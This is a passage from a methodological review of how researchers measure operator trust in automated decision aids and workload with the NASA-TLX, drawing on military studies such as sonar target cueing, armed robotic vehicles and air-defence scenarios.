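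This is a reason to look at the total as well, but not to publish it without the two separate scores, which readers cannot recover from the total.

### Trust after a night without sleep

Separate scores were informative in an experiment with Navy-style searches of the seabed. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, recruited 41 service members trained in undersea threat detection and analysed results from 36. Participants searched sonar images for dangerous objects while an aid drew dashed circles around possible targets, and they accepted or rejected each circle. They completed four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep. Three of the sessions included the aid, and participants filled in an adapted Jian checklist after each of those.

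Average trust fell from 3.40 after the first session with the aid to 3.20 after the session that began around half past midnight and 2.91 after the one at seven the next morning. Distrust stayed about the same, as did the rates at which the operators accepted and rejected the aid's suggestions.

Smith and colleagues scored familiarity separately, so their trust score covers items 6 to 11. If distrust and familiarity did not change, a fall of 0.49 in the trust score would have lowered the average of all 12 items by only about 0.25. A reader also could not have told from that average whether the operators had lost confidence in the aid or begun to suspect it.

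It isn't clear why trust fell. By the final session the operators were more tired, but they had also seen more of the aid's mistakes. Smith and colleagues lean towards fatigue, partly because the operators did not report growing more familiar with the aid. This is weak evidence, since a person can notice several more false alarms without feeling any more familiar with the software. They conclude only that the fall was due to "fatigue and/or use", because the study could not distinguish the two. A comparison group that used the aid three times while rested could separate these effects.

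### Other scales

For each item on Kristin Schaefer's human-robot trust scale, the respondent estimates what percentage of the time the robot will act in a desired way. The students in Boyce and colleagues' study rated a pictured robot on a 14-item short form of this scale. They also completed an 11-item version of the Jian checklist before and after the task.

Average scores on the two scales moved in the same directions. The group that saw the hazards went up on both, from 57 to 61 on the checklist and from 75% to 79% on Schaefer's scale, while the other two groups fell slightly on both. Changes in the checklist totals differed between the three groups by slightly more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.045), and changes in the Schaefer scores did not (p = 0.68). With 15 people in each group, this is poor evidence that the scales measure different things.

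Boyce and colleagues also tried a 16-question version that covers four stages of the machine's work: gathering information, analysing it, suggesting decisions and carrying them out. A version like this would suit a weapon such as Patriot, because its operators might have good reason to trust the tracking but doubt the identification, and they can't report that difference by rating statements about "the system" as a whole.

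All these researchers changed the checklist to suit their experiments. Scharowski and colleagues replaced one word, Smith and colleagues named the particular aid, and Boyce and colleagues used 11 items. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification of the "Trust in Automated Systems Scale"* (2025) warns that such changes can easily undermine a validated scale. The problem is clearest when researchers drop an item, because the highest possible total falls from 84 to 77 and a score of 60 no longer means the same thing.

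Even 12 items are too many to answer after every target. In one of the Army experiments that Wright and colleagues pooled, participants were given the checklist up to 22 times, and the researchers discarded 95 of the 308 forms, although some of the discarded forms came from stand-ins for missing participants. A single question, such as "How much do you trust the aid right now?", takes seconds to answer and can detect a drop in trust right after a failure, when the drop may have faded by the end of the session. Wright and colleagues' 20 participants answered one such question, about how reliable the agent seemed, several times in each scenario.

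People who thought the agent made more errors reported less trust with all four versions, but significantly more distrust with only one. This could mean that the distrust items measure something other than doubts about performance, as words like "deceptive" might suggest. Alternatively, the experiment had only 20 people and may have been too small to detect a link with distrust in the other three versions.

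Scharowski and colleagues advise against measuring something as complicated as trust with a single question, partly because researchers often write their own, so the results can't be compared across studies. Asking about trust in the middle of a task might also remind operators to check the aid. A sensible compromise is to ask one fixed question during the task and give the full checklist at the end. Giving some participants only the checklist would show whether the interruptions affected the results.

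### A questionnaire for armed robots

None of these scales is about weapons. In 2023 the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to develop ways to assure that military AI is trustworthy, with an emphasis on how people interact with it. The task of measuring trust in AI-enabled weapons went to a behavioural research laboratory at the US Army's armaments centre in New Jersey.

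Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) present a new questionnaire in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* because they judged the existing scales, including Jian's and Schaefer's, too general for battle. The scales' developers had tested them mainly on civilians or on young military personnel with little operational experience, and the stress of combat and the lethal consequences of a mistake might change what trust involves. These are good reasons to try a new questionnaire, but they do not show that the old scales fail with soldiers. Testing that would require giving soldiers both the old scales and the new questionnaire.

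The laboratory wrote its questions with advice from experts at West Point, including a major and a sergeant first class. Soldiers compare the AI with a "battle buddy", or fellow soldier, and can explain each answer. The questions cover actions that could get people killed: staying concealed, avoiding fire on friendly troops, providing covering fire, guarding a flank, and carrying out kill orders without constant supervision. Some questions use a scale from 1 to 5, some are true-or-false, and some require a short written answer.

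In all, 114 soldiers took part, at six events:

| Event | Soldiers | When they answered trust questions |
|---|---|---|
| Table-top war game | 13 | After each scenario |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | After each of four demonstrations |
| Virtual environment | 26 | After using a simulated armed drone and four-legged robot |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Before and after training, then after platoon and company missions |
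| Engineering event | 23 | Before and after training, then after the exercises |
| Live fire | 24 | Before and after training, then after using the weapon |

At the live-fire event, equipment failed in ways that experimenters usually have to stage in a simulator. The soldiers' drones worked with varying success, and the exercise ended when all three had broken. The armed four-legged robot also malfunctioned, so only four of its six users could finish aligning its sights and complete a round of practice. Experimenters can use such an event to study how trust changes after a real breakdown, but they cannot choose when the breakdown happens or repeat it for the next group.

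Mezzacappa and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the answers from three of the events, which had 67 participants in total, and found four factors. One covered following the mission plan and working properly, another covered negligence and danger, and a third covered how the machine compares with a soldier. The fourth made little sense because it consisted of positive questions about trust that counted negatively. The researchers concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", which they blamed partly on confusing questions and questions that asked two things at once.

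The questionnaire has therefore not yet been validated, and the laboratory has not published trust scores from the six events. The factors about functioning and danger look rather like the trust and distrust halves of the Jian checklist. Mezzacappa (2025) listed only these two factors in a March presentation, *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations*. If they hold up in a larger sample, the new questionnaire may be closer to the Jian checklist than its designers expected.

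### Comparing trust with reliability

A high score on any of these scales is evidence of over-trust only if the aid is not reliable enough to justify it. A rating of 6 out of 7 may be far too high for an aid that is right 70% of the time but reasonable for one that is right 99.9% of the time.

The undersea experiment illustrates the difficulty. For security reasons, Smith and colleagues could not publish how often their aid was right, so outsiders can't tell whether the fall in operators' trust from 3.40 to 2.91 brought it closer to what the aid deserved or further from it.

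Even when an aid's reliability is known, a trust rating alone cannot show whether an operator's trust matches it, because no point on a seven-point scale corresponds to being right 90% of the time. One solution is to vary the reliability and see whether trust changes with it. If two groups report the same trust in aids that are 90% and 70% reliable, as roughly happened in Wilson and colleagues' drone simulator, at least one group is probably miscalibrated, but the ratings do not show which.

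Another solution is to measure trust in the same units as reliability, by asking operators how many of the aid's next 100 alerts will be right. An operator who answers 95 about an aid that is right 80% of the time has overestimated it by 15 points. This estimate leaves out part of what trust means, such as how willing the operator is to be vulnerable to the aid's errors, but the researcher can compare it with the aid's actual accuracy. Schaefer's percentages can't be checked this way because they are averages over 14 kinds of behaviour, so there is no single accuracy figure to compare them with.

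In the armaments centre's study *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025) asked 22 soldiers how confident an AI would have to be before they acted on its output. The soldiers answered for three kinds of target and several steps of an attack, and the average answer was between 70% and 80%. If an AI's confidence figures are accurate, people who act on identifications made with 75% confidence will be wrong one time in four. On a separate questionnaire, soldiers wanted at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted no chance at all of hitting their own side. The answers may be compatible, since a soldier could accept 75% for tracking a vehicle and demand much more before firing. Mezzacappa and colleagues urge caution about thresholds based on so few people.

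The comparison also has to be specific to the situation. Suppose an aid correctly identifies all of 90 missiles but only 5 of 10 friendly jets. An operator who expects it to be right 95% of the time has judged its overall accuracy perfectly, but trusts it far too much whenever a jet appears.

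## Measuring trust from what operators do

Simulator software can record what operators do with an aid from second to second, without stopping the task to question them. Researchers often use these records to measure trust, because people tend to leave work to machines they trust and check the ones they doubt. But people also rely on an aid because they are busy or under orders, and ignore it because they are good at the job themselves.

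### What the software can log

*Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) describes nine kinds of behaviour that researchers have used to measure trust. The table lists those that best suit a weapons simulator, along with how long the aid is switched on, which is the simplest measure of reliance.

| Behaviour | What the software logs | What can change it while trust stays the same |
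|---|---|---|
| Time switched on | Share of the session in which the aid is running | Orders that set a default mode |
| Delegation | Tasks the operator hands to the aid without a prompt | How tedious the task is by hand |
| Alert compliance | Share of the aid's prompts or alerts on which the operator acts | Workload |
| Verification | How often the operator opens the raw data before accepting advice | How long a check takes |
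| Intervention | How often, and how soon, the operator overrides the aid | The stakes, and the operator's own skill |

Response speed is hard to interpret because both fast and slow responses can suggest trust. Accepting a recommendation quickly suggests trust, because a doubtful operator would stop to consider it. But when the aid fails, a slow reaction can also suggest trust, because the operator was not ready to take over. Kohn and colleagues call the evidence on reaction times mixed. To measure time to override, a researcher has to start the clock when the failure first becomes visible and also record what the operator does next, because an operator who spends ten seconds checking the altitude reading has the same override time as one who spends ten seconds looking at another screen.

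How often operators check an aid's output depends on how much time or effort each check takes. Some experimenters add a penalty, such as 30 seconds per check, to imitate the effort of checking in real work. Without a penalty, operators with little else to do may check everything, however much they trust the aid.

High workload can lead people to rely on an aid they doubt. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* notes that people under high workload often choose to rely on automation they know is imperfect. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes people deferring to an aid on a hard task even when they would do better alone, which Wickens and Dixon compared to clinging to a "concrete life preserver".

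Self-confidence matters because the alternative to the aid is usually the operator's own judgement. In the dissertation *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), people looked for hostile ships and could choose whether to use an aid. They used it more the further their trust in it exceeded their confidence in themselves. A gunner who improves with practice may therefore switch the aid off more often without trusting it any less.

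Orders can leave operators no choice about using automation. If a Patriot crew left its system in automatic mode all day in 2003, the log would mostly have been evidence that the crew followed the Army's guidance, rather than that it trusted the system.

### Why alarms and silence need separate scores

An aid that looks for threats either raises an alert or stays silent, which implies that nothing is wrong. *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* measures how operators respond to each. Alert compliance is the share of alerts that the operator acts on. Reliance is the share of cases without an alert in which the operator takes no action.

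Suppose 100 aircraft approach, 50 hostile and 50 friendly. Aid A flags every hostile aircraft but also 20 friendly ones. Aid B never flags a friendly aircraft but misses 20 hostile ones. Each makes 20 mistakes, so both are 80% reliable.

| | Aid A (false alarms) | Aid B (misses) |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that are right | 50 of 70 (71%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Silences that are right | 30 of 30 (100%) | 50 of 70 (71%) |
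| Alert compliance | 49 of 70 (70%) | 30 of 30 (100%) |
| Reliance | 30 of 30 (100%) | 49 of 70 (70%) |
| Agreement with the aid overall | 79 of 100 | 79 of 100 |

The operator of aid A has learned that its alarms are often false and acts on only 70% of them. The operator of aid B has learned that it can miss threats and acts against some aircraft that it did not flag. Both operators have an agreement score of 79%, so the score alone would not show that they need to check different aircraft.

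Designers choose between these errors when they set how much evidence an aid needs before it raises an alert. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) write in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* that automated target recognition systems use a low threshold, which reduces the risk of missing a target but produces many false alarms. A low threshold makes sense for finding mines on sonar, the task in their experiment, where a false alarm leads to a second look. It is more dangerous for an air-defence system in automatic mode, which may fire in response to a false alarm.

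*Automation reliability in unmanned aerial vehicle control* (2006) applied the distinction to people flying simulated drones. It linked false alarms to lower compliance with alerts, and misses to lower reliance. It remained unclear whether the type of error caused the difference, because false alarms are often more noticeable than misses and people might have been reacting to the mistakes they saw.

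In *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (February 2026), Jackson, Sato and colleagues tested this by making the two kinds of error equally noticeable. They had 68 people monitor simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid that was prone either to false alarms or to misses. People complied with alerts more when the aid was prone to misses, and relied on its silence more when it was prone to false alarms. Trust ratings fell by a similar amount with both. From the ratings alone, a researcher could tell that people trusted each aid less, but not whether they had begun to doubt its alarms or its silence.

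The invented example also shows a weakness in these fractions. Someone who ignored both aids and identified every aircraft correctly would act on 50 of aid A's 70 alerts and leave all 30 silent cases alone. With aid B, they would act on all 30 alerts and leave 50 of the 70 silent cases alone. These scores are almost the same as those in the table, although this person did not use the aids. An experiment that scores simple agreement will therefore show part of the difference between error types whatever people think of the aid. Logging whether the operator opened the raw data helps, as does scoring only the cases in which the operator's own first answer differed from the advice.

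When a console has several aids, an operator's use of one may also depend on how reliable the others are. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, Jackson (2026) had people monitor two drones and found that when one was unreliable, they trusted and used the other less, even though it was perfectly reliable. Operators who neglect a good identification aid may therefore be reacting to a bad tracking aid on the next screen.

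### Seventeen Army aviators

Few studies have measured lasting trust, current trust, workload and behaviour in the same military operators. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a report in the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory's 2026 series, reports all four measures for 17 serving aviators with an average of about 2,200 flight hours. In each of four five-minute trials, the aviators tracked a target, managed resources, monitored systems and handled communications at the same time.

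An aid could take over any of the jobs. The aviators could hand one over at any time, which counted as delegation. They could also accept a prompt that appeared when their performance fell below a threshold, which counted as alert compliance. The software also logged how long the aid was on. Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about their general tendency to trust automation. They rated their workload on a slider during each trial and completed the Jian checklist after it.

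On the two trust questionnaires, aviators who tended to trust automation in general also gave this aid higher ratings, although the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). A habit of choosing high numbers on both could also have contributed.

Neither questionnaire predicted how long the aviators used the aid, whether they delegated jobs to it or whether they accepted its prompts. Delegation depended much more on the job. Aviators delegated resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. A single trust score for all four jobs could hardly have predicted these differences.

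The average workload rating was higher where aviators followed prompts (20.8) than where they did not (15.9). This fits the idea that busy people accept help more readily. But prompts appeared only when performance dropped, so difficult periods may also have given aviators more prompts to accept.

The aviators also tended to keep the aid on longer when they had delegated a job than when they had accepted a prompt. Ranes and colleagues see this as a sign that people stay with automation they have chosen themselves. Timing could also explain the difference, because an aviator can delegate at the start of a trial, whereas a prompt comes only after something has gone wrong and less time is left.

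The aid was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two, and the aviators used it about equally at both levels. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators considered both versions good enough. The aviators may also have missed the difference, because the researchers lowered reliability by making the aid slower and less precise, which is harder to notice in five minutes than a series of plainly wrong answers. Ranes and colleagues do not report whether trust ratings differed between the two versions, so it is unclear whether the aviators' trust was calibrated.

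Ranes and colleagues conclude that there is a "belief-behavior gap", with no relationship between what aviators reported and how much they used the aid. A sample of 17 is too small to show that there was no relationship. In a simple comparison between 17 people, a correlation must reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant. Even if the measured correlation were exactly zero, the true one could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.48 to 0.48. The four checklists per aviator add some information, but much less than four times as many aviators would. The study is decent evidence against a very close link between trust and use, but provides little evidence for or against a weak or moderate one.

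### Ratings and behaviour in larger samples

Other research suggests that trust ratings are usually only weakly related to use of automation. Patton averaged the correlations from published studies and obtained about 0.15, so differences in trust account for about 2% of the variation in use. The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from a sample of six people. Reliably detecting a true correlation of 0.15 would take about 350 participants, about 20 times as many as the aviator study had.

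Patton suggests that how much people look at an aid may be a better behavioural measure of trust, because people who trusted an aid more tended to look at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. The evidence is thin because the average combines only three correlations, two from samples of 35 people and one from a sample of six. It also leaves out a study in which people had to click to see more information and those who trusted more tended to click more.

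The published version of the review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), also examined experiments that changed an aid's reliability. Higher reliability raised both trust and use, but it raised trust ratings twice as fast. A more reliable aid will therefore probably increase both. But because trust and use correlate only weakly between people, a trust questionnaire is a poor way to identify the operators who will use the aid too much.

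Operators' behaviour occasionally changes without a matching change in their trust ratings. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024), 80 people judged whether images contained more blue or more orange with the help of an automated aid. Over 300 trials, the aid improved from 50% to 100% reliable for half of them and deteriorated from 100% to 50% for the rest. Average trust ratings hardly changed in either group. When people disagreed with the aid, the share of cases in which they switched to its answer rose by about 2 percentage points per block of 50 trials with the improving aid and fell by about 3 with the deteriorating one.

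People may not have sensed the change, although it looks as if they did and couldn't report it. A perfect aid disagrees with people only when they are wrong, and they are probably less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones. So they would switch to the aid's answer more often as it improved, even if their opinion of it never changed.

### How trust moves from trial to trial

Averaging trust over a whole session hides how it changes after each mistake. Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, tracked the trust of 75 people over 40 trials of a memory test. In each trial, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received an aid's suggestion and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

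Failures lowered trust more than successes raised it, and the size of each step depended on what the advice did for the person:

| The aid's suggestion | What happened to the person's answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Already right, stayed right | +1.2 |
| Right | Changed from wrong to right | +1.9 |
| Right | Stayed wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Stayed right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Changed from right to wrong | −5.0 |
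| Wrong | Already wrong, stayed wrong | −4.2 |

If a typical success adds 1.6 points and a typical failure removes 4.3, it takes almost three successes to make up for one failure. Trust rises over time only if the aid is right more than 4.3/(4.3 + 1.6) of the time, or about 73%. The final ratings are roughly in line with this. After 40 trials, average trust was 57 in an aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 in one right 80% of the time and 82 in one right 90% of the time. The steps cannot stay the same size forever, because the scale stops at 100.

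People lost less trust in the aid after it made a mistake if they avoided the consequences. Yang and colleagues find this "disconcerting", with good reason, since the aid was equally wrong either way. An air-defence operator who notices in time that the software has misidentified a jet learns as much about the software's reliability as one who shoots the jet down, but may trust the software more afterwards.

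People gave these ratings straight after learning the result. To test whether behaviour changes in the same way, a researcher can compare the operator's checks and overrides in the ten or so decisions before a planted failure with those in the ten after it. A short window is useful because an operator who checks everything for two minutes after a failure and then stops will look only slightly more careful if the checks are averaged over an hour.

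### Armed robotic vehicles at Fort Carson

The Army has also compared trust with behaviour during live-fire gunnery. At Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020, soldiers in a modified armoured vehicle operated armed unmanned vehicles by remote control. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) studied four robotic-vehicle crews, each with an operator and a gunner. Three crews scored at least 600 out of 700 points in gunnery, and the least experienced crew scored 299.

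Trust was low to moderate. On a scale from 0 to 100, the robotic vehicles' operators rated their trust in the camera and awareness systems at 26 on average, and the gunners rated theirs at 51. Operators rated the trustworthiness of the robotic vehicle itself at 1.6 on a seven-point scale, and gunners rated it at 3.5. Even after substantial training, the soldiers did many tasks by hand and were slow to take up the new technology.

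Here the ratings and the behaviour agree, but Brewer and colleagues mention reasons other than distrust why the soldiers may have driven by hand. The vehicle's speed was limited in autonomous mode for safety, so even a crew that trusted it completely might have driven by hand to go faster. The displays and vehicles also had technical faults, which could have reduced trust but could also have reduced use directly, because a soldier cannot use a feature that is not working. Brewer and colleagues give no figures for how long crews spent in each mode, and eight soldiers are too few to separate these causes.

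The gunners also gave the vehicle's self-driving an average trust rating of 2.0 out of 7, even though driving was the operator's job and they did not use it. Brewer and colleagues think the operators may have influenced these ratings. If a crew member's trust rating partly reflects a colleague's opinion, it makes little sense to compare it with that crew member's own behaviour. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking each person only about functions they have used and by collecting the answers before the crew discusses the mission.

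### When ratings and behaviour disagree

An operator might rate an air-defence aid 2 out of 7 for trust but accept nearly all its recommendations without checking them. The rating could be careless, or the operator could distrust the aid and have no practical alternative. Researchers can use the log to help tell which. If aircraft arrived every eight seconds and a check took ten, the operator could not have checked every recommendation, so the acceptance rate gives almost no information about trust.

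If there was time to check, the researcher can replay a few decisions straight after the session and ask why the operator accepted each one. People don't always explain their own behaviour accurately, so it also helps to rerun the scenario with one thing changed. If there are half as many aircraft, an operator who had been too busy to check should start checking. One who still does not check may trust the aid more than the questionnaire suggests, or may not know how to check it. Ratings of workload and self-confidence from the same minutes help to distinguish between these explanations, so they are worth collecting even in a study of trust.

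The opposite case, in which an operator reports high trust but frequently overrides the aid, is often less worrying. The operator may be skilled, or may have orders to confirm every target personally. The overrides become a problem if they are wrong more often than the aid is.

Behaviour in a realistic scenario with planted errors predicts whether an operator will stop a bad shot better than the trust rating does, because an operator can doubt the aid and still not intervene. The rating is more useful for choosing a remedy. An operator who doubts the aid but has no time to check it needs more time or another crew member, while one who sees no reason to check needs to learn where the aid fails. Averaging the rating and the behaviour into a single trust score would give the doubtful operator a middling result and hide which remedy to try.

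## Measuring workload with the NASA-TLX

An operator who doubts an aid but accepts its advice without checking it may have too much else to do. Researchers usually measure how hard the work feels with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), in which operators rate a task on six scales. It measures *workload*, the mental and physical strain a task puts on the person doing it. The same air-defence scenario can therefore have a higher workload for a trainee than for an instructor.

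### Six ratings and fifteen choices

*Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)* (Hart and Staveland, 1988) draws on 16 experiments in which 247 people rated tasks ranging from memory tests to simulated flight. Hart and Staveland started with nine possible sources of workload and ended with six. Operators rate each one by marking a line divided into 20 equal intervals, and the researcher converts the mark to a number from 0 to 100.

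| Scale | What the operator rates | 0 means | 100 means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, remembering, searching | Low | High |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, turning, controlling | Low | High |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure from the pace of the task | Low | High |
| Performance | Success in meeting the goals of the task | Good | Poor |
| Effort | How hard it was to reach that performance | Low | High |
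| Frustration | Feeling insecure, irritated or stressed | Low | High |

A low number is good on the performance scale, because people who are doing well usually have a lower workload. Taylor (2026) found in *Tipping the Scales* that this reversed scale confuses people and leads to mistaken answers. An operator who did well and means to mark 20, but marks 80, adds 10 points to the average of the six scales. Researchers can catch some of these mistakes by comparing each performance rating with what the operator achieved.

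The operator also compares the scales with one another. Six scales make 15 pairs, and in each pair the operator picks the one that contributed more to the workload of this task. The number of times the operator picks a scale, from 0 to 5, is its weight. The overall score is then

workload = (sum of each rating × its weight) / 15

where 15 is the sum of the weights. Suppose that an air-defence operator gives these answers after a simulated raid:

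| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 65 | 3 | 195 |
| Frustration | 35 | 1 | 35 |
| Total | 300 | 15 | 990 |

The weighted score is 990/15, or 66. Many researchers skip the 15 choices and take the plain average of the ratings, known as *Raw TLX*, which here is 300/6, or 50.

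Half of this 16-point gap comes from physical demand. The operator sat at a console and never picked physical demand as the bigger contributor, so its rating of 10 lowers the raw average but doesn't affect the weighted one. The other five ratings average 58, which is 8 points above the raw average. The remaining 8 points come from the extra weight on mental and temporal demand, which the operator rated highest.

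### Weighted or raw

Hart's *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (2006) reviewed 550 studies and found that leaving out the weights was the most common change to the method. In 29 studies that compared raw and weighted scores, the raw score was sometimes more sensitive to differences between tasks, sometimes less and sometimes equally sensitive. Hart concluded that "it seems you can take your pick".

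Researchers often don't say whether they used the raw or the weighted version of the NASA-TLX. Babaei, Dingler and colleagues (2025), in *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?*, examined 75 papers on human-computer interaction. Fourteen reported using the raw version and two the weighted one. Babaei and colleagues assume the rest did not use weights, and describe Raw TLX as the recommended form. NASA's web page still describes the overall score as a weighted average.

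A reader cannot compare a raw score from one study with a weighted score from another, because the gap between them depends on each operator's answers. The gap was 16 points in the invented example. Mansikka and Virtanen (2026), in *Streamlining NASA Task Load Index for Simulated Fighter Missions*, calculated both scores for 711 missions by 20 F/A-18 pilots and got averages of 43.2 raw and 47.0 weighted, a gap of less than 4 points. Changes in the two scores can't be compared either. If a new display lowered the operator's mental demand rating from 80 to 60 and changed nothing else, the weighted score would fall by 6.7 points and the raw score by 3.3.

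The argument for weights is that the six scales seldom matter equally. In *Weight watchers*, Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2021) accept this and think Raw TLX is justified only when the scales are known to be about equally important. But they found faults in the paired comparisons. Operators cannot rate two scales as equally important. No scale can get more than 5/15 of the total weight, and a scale that matters only slightly less than the other five loses every comparison and drops out of the score.

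Virtanen and colleagues suggest alternatives such as the Swing method, in which the operator gives the most important scale 100 points and each of the others up to 100. The pilots in Mansikka and Virtanen's study used this method. At least one of them put 49% of the total weight on mental demand, which the 15 comparisons would have limited to 33%.

The pilots gave physical demand the lowest ratings and weights, and Mansikka and Virtanen recommend leaving it out for simulated fighter missions. They also say that mental demand, temporal demand and frustration are enough when time is very short. That advice needs more caution. Those three ratings correlated at 0.83 with the full raw score, but they make up half of that score, so some correlation was inevitable. The article's text also lists effort among the scales with the highest ratings, while its table gives effort an average of 41 and frustration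 55. If the two labels were swapped, the short version should include effort instead of frustration.

For a weapons console, a sensible choice is to collect all six ratings and the weights, and to publish them with both the weighted and unweighted totals. This adds at most a couple of minutes for the operator and lets other researchers make whichever comparison they need.

### When to ask

According to NASA's manual, operators can give the ratings during a task, after a segment of it or at the end. Asking for ratings during a simulated raid interrupts it, but asking afterwards relies on memory. Hart and Staveland point out that only the most recent experience is directly available to someone giving a rating. An operator who has spent 50 quiet minutes and then 10 frantic ones may therefore mostly rate the frantic ones. Watching a recording while giving the ratings can help, and the manual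 cites a helicopter simulation and a supervisory-control simulation in which people did this and little information was lost.

The order of the tasks also affects the ratings, because people judge workload against what they have just been doing. A raid of ten aircraft may seem easier after a raid of twenty than after a raid of five. Researchers can reduce this effect by showing everyone the easiest and hardest scenarios during practice, and by varying the order between participants. Hart and Staveland also suggest having everyone rate the tasks against a similar reference task.

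Participants need practice with both the scales and the console. In Hart and Staveland's research, frustration became a less important source of workload as people got better at a task. If every operator works without the aid first and with it second, practice alone could lower the second score and make the aid look helpful.

Sources differ on when to collect the weights. Hart and Staveland's original procedure collects them after the task, and the manual says that operators need at least some experience of the task first. Hart's 2006 review describes operators choosing the weights at the start of a study, according to their personal definition of workload. Virtanen and colleagues also prefer to collect the weights before the ratings, so that the ratings do not influence them. Collecting the weights after the practice runs and before the scored ones meets most of these concerns.

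Researchers who weight the scales should usually keep the same weights for every version of the task. If the operator in the example gave identical ratings after a second session, but now ranked frustration as the biggest contributor, followed by performance, effort, mental demand, temporal demand and physical demand, the weighted score would drop from 66 to 51. An aid that turns a control task into a monitoring task may change which scales matter, but readers need to see that change separately from a change in the ratings.

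Hart and Staveland found that people gave ratings about 7 points higher on a computer than on paper, though the pattern across tasks was almost the same. When people repeated the ratings four weeks later, the two sets correlated at 0.83. The method is therefore fairly consistent if a study uses either paper or a computer throughout.

The main validation study was small, with six men performing 13 tasks. The HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025) gives the scale 38% on a checklist of good practice in questionnaire development. The hundreds of later studies provide better evidence that ratings usually change when a task gets harder, but they do not establish what the total score means.

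### Whether the total means anything

Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, argue that researchers should not combine the six ratings. They tested the ratings and found that, for groups, researchers can usually treat a scale as having equal steps, so that going from 20 to 30 is as big a change as going from 60 to 70. For one person, the ratings give only an order, so 70 is more than 60 by an unknown amount. They concluded that both the weighted and the raw totals are mathematically meaningless.

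In measurement theory, a comparison is meaningless if its result depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Suppose operators rate one display 60 for mental demand and 30 for frustration, and another 50 and 44. The second has the higher average, 47 against 45. But if ten points of frustration add only as much workload as five points of mental demand, the frustration ratings should count half, and the first display has the higher total, 75 against 72. The ratings alone are not enough to determine how many points of frustration equal one point of mental demand. The weights are meant to help with this, but they are based on choices about which scale matters more, not how much more.

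Hart and Staveland admitted in 1988 that the numbers "may not have provided even interval data", meaning that the steps might not be equal. Their practical defence was that the ratings changed reliably when they made a task harder. *Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* offers a related defence, that measures like this one are meant to predict and need not correspond to something real. This is reasonable if the total predicts something useful, such as when operators start to miss aircraft, but researchers have to show that it does so for their own task.

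Babaei and colleagues take the opposite view from Bolton and colleagues on how to report the results. They think researchers who want to compare workload should calculate the overall score, because Hart and Staveland chose the six scales for their correlation with overall workload. The "mental demand" scale does not measure mental workload by itself.

The disagreement often makes no practical difference. If all six ratings are higher with one display than with another, that display has the higher total under any fixed set of weights. The total becomes misleading when the ratings move in different directions, for example when an aid reduces time pressure but increases frustration, and the separate ratings are then the main result. However, testing all six raises the risk of a false positive. If the display had no effect and the scales were independent, there would be a 26% chance of at least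 one "significant" difference at the usual 5% level. Researchers can limit this risk by naming, before they collect the data, the scales they expect to change.

### No agreed limit for "too high"

Commanders and designers would like a "redline", a score above which an operator has too much to do. Hart wrote in 2006 that researchers were far from finding one that would work across tasks, and later collections of scores have not established one.

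According to Babaei and colleagues, Grier (2015) gathered 1,173 overall scores from 237 papers and found that they ranged from 6.21 to 88.5. Two groups of people who only had to wait still averaged 12.0 and 14.8. Hertzum (2021) collected values from 556 papers and found an average of 42, which varied with the type of work, the technology and the region.

These figures help a researcher see whether a score is unusual. The example's raw score of 50 is somewhat above Hertzum's average, but that average mostly describes ordinary experimental tasks and does not mark the point where people begin to fail. An operator with a score of 50 might be coping well or missing every fourth aircraft. Babaei and colleagues also cite evidence that ratings follow an S-shaped curve as workload rises, so equal steps in the score do not represent equal steps in workload. A score of 80 therefore does not mean a third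 more workload than a score of 60.

A local limit is more realistic. The researcher can add aircraft to the scenario until operators start to miss them, and record their NASA-TLX scores at that point. This limit would apply only to that console and similar crews, and it would probably be a range, because people use the scales differently.

### Ratings and performance

Workload ratings are sometimes closely related to performance. In a computer game that Hart and Staveland used to simulate supervisory control, average scores rose from 200 in the hardest version to 700 in the easiest, while average workload fell from 73 to 47. But Hart's later review found that the two are often not closely related. People may perform a difficult task well, but only with effort they could not sustain for long. They may also find an apparently undemanding watch very tiring because it is boring, which is relevant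 to crews who monitor a quiet radar display for hours.

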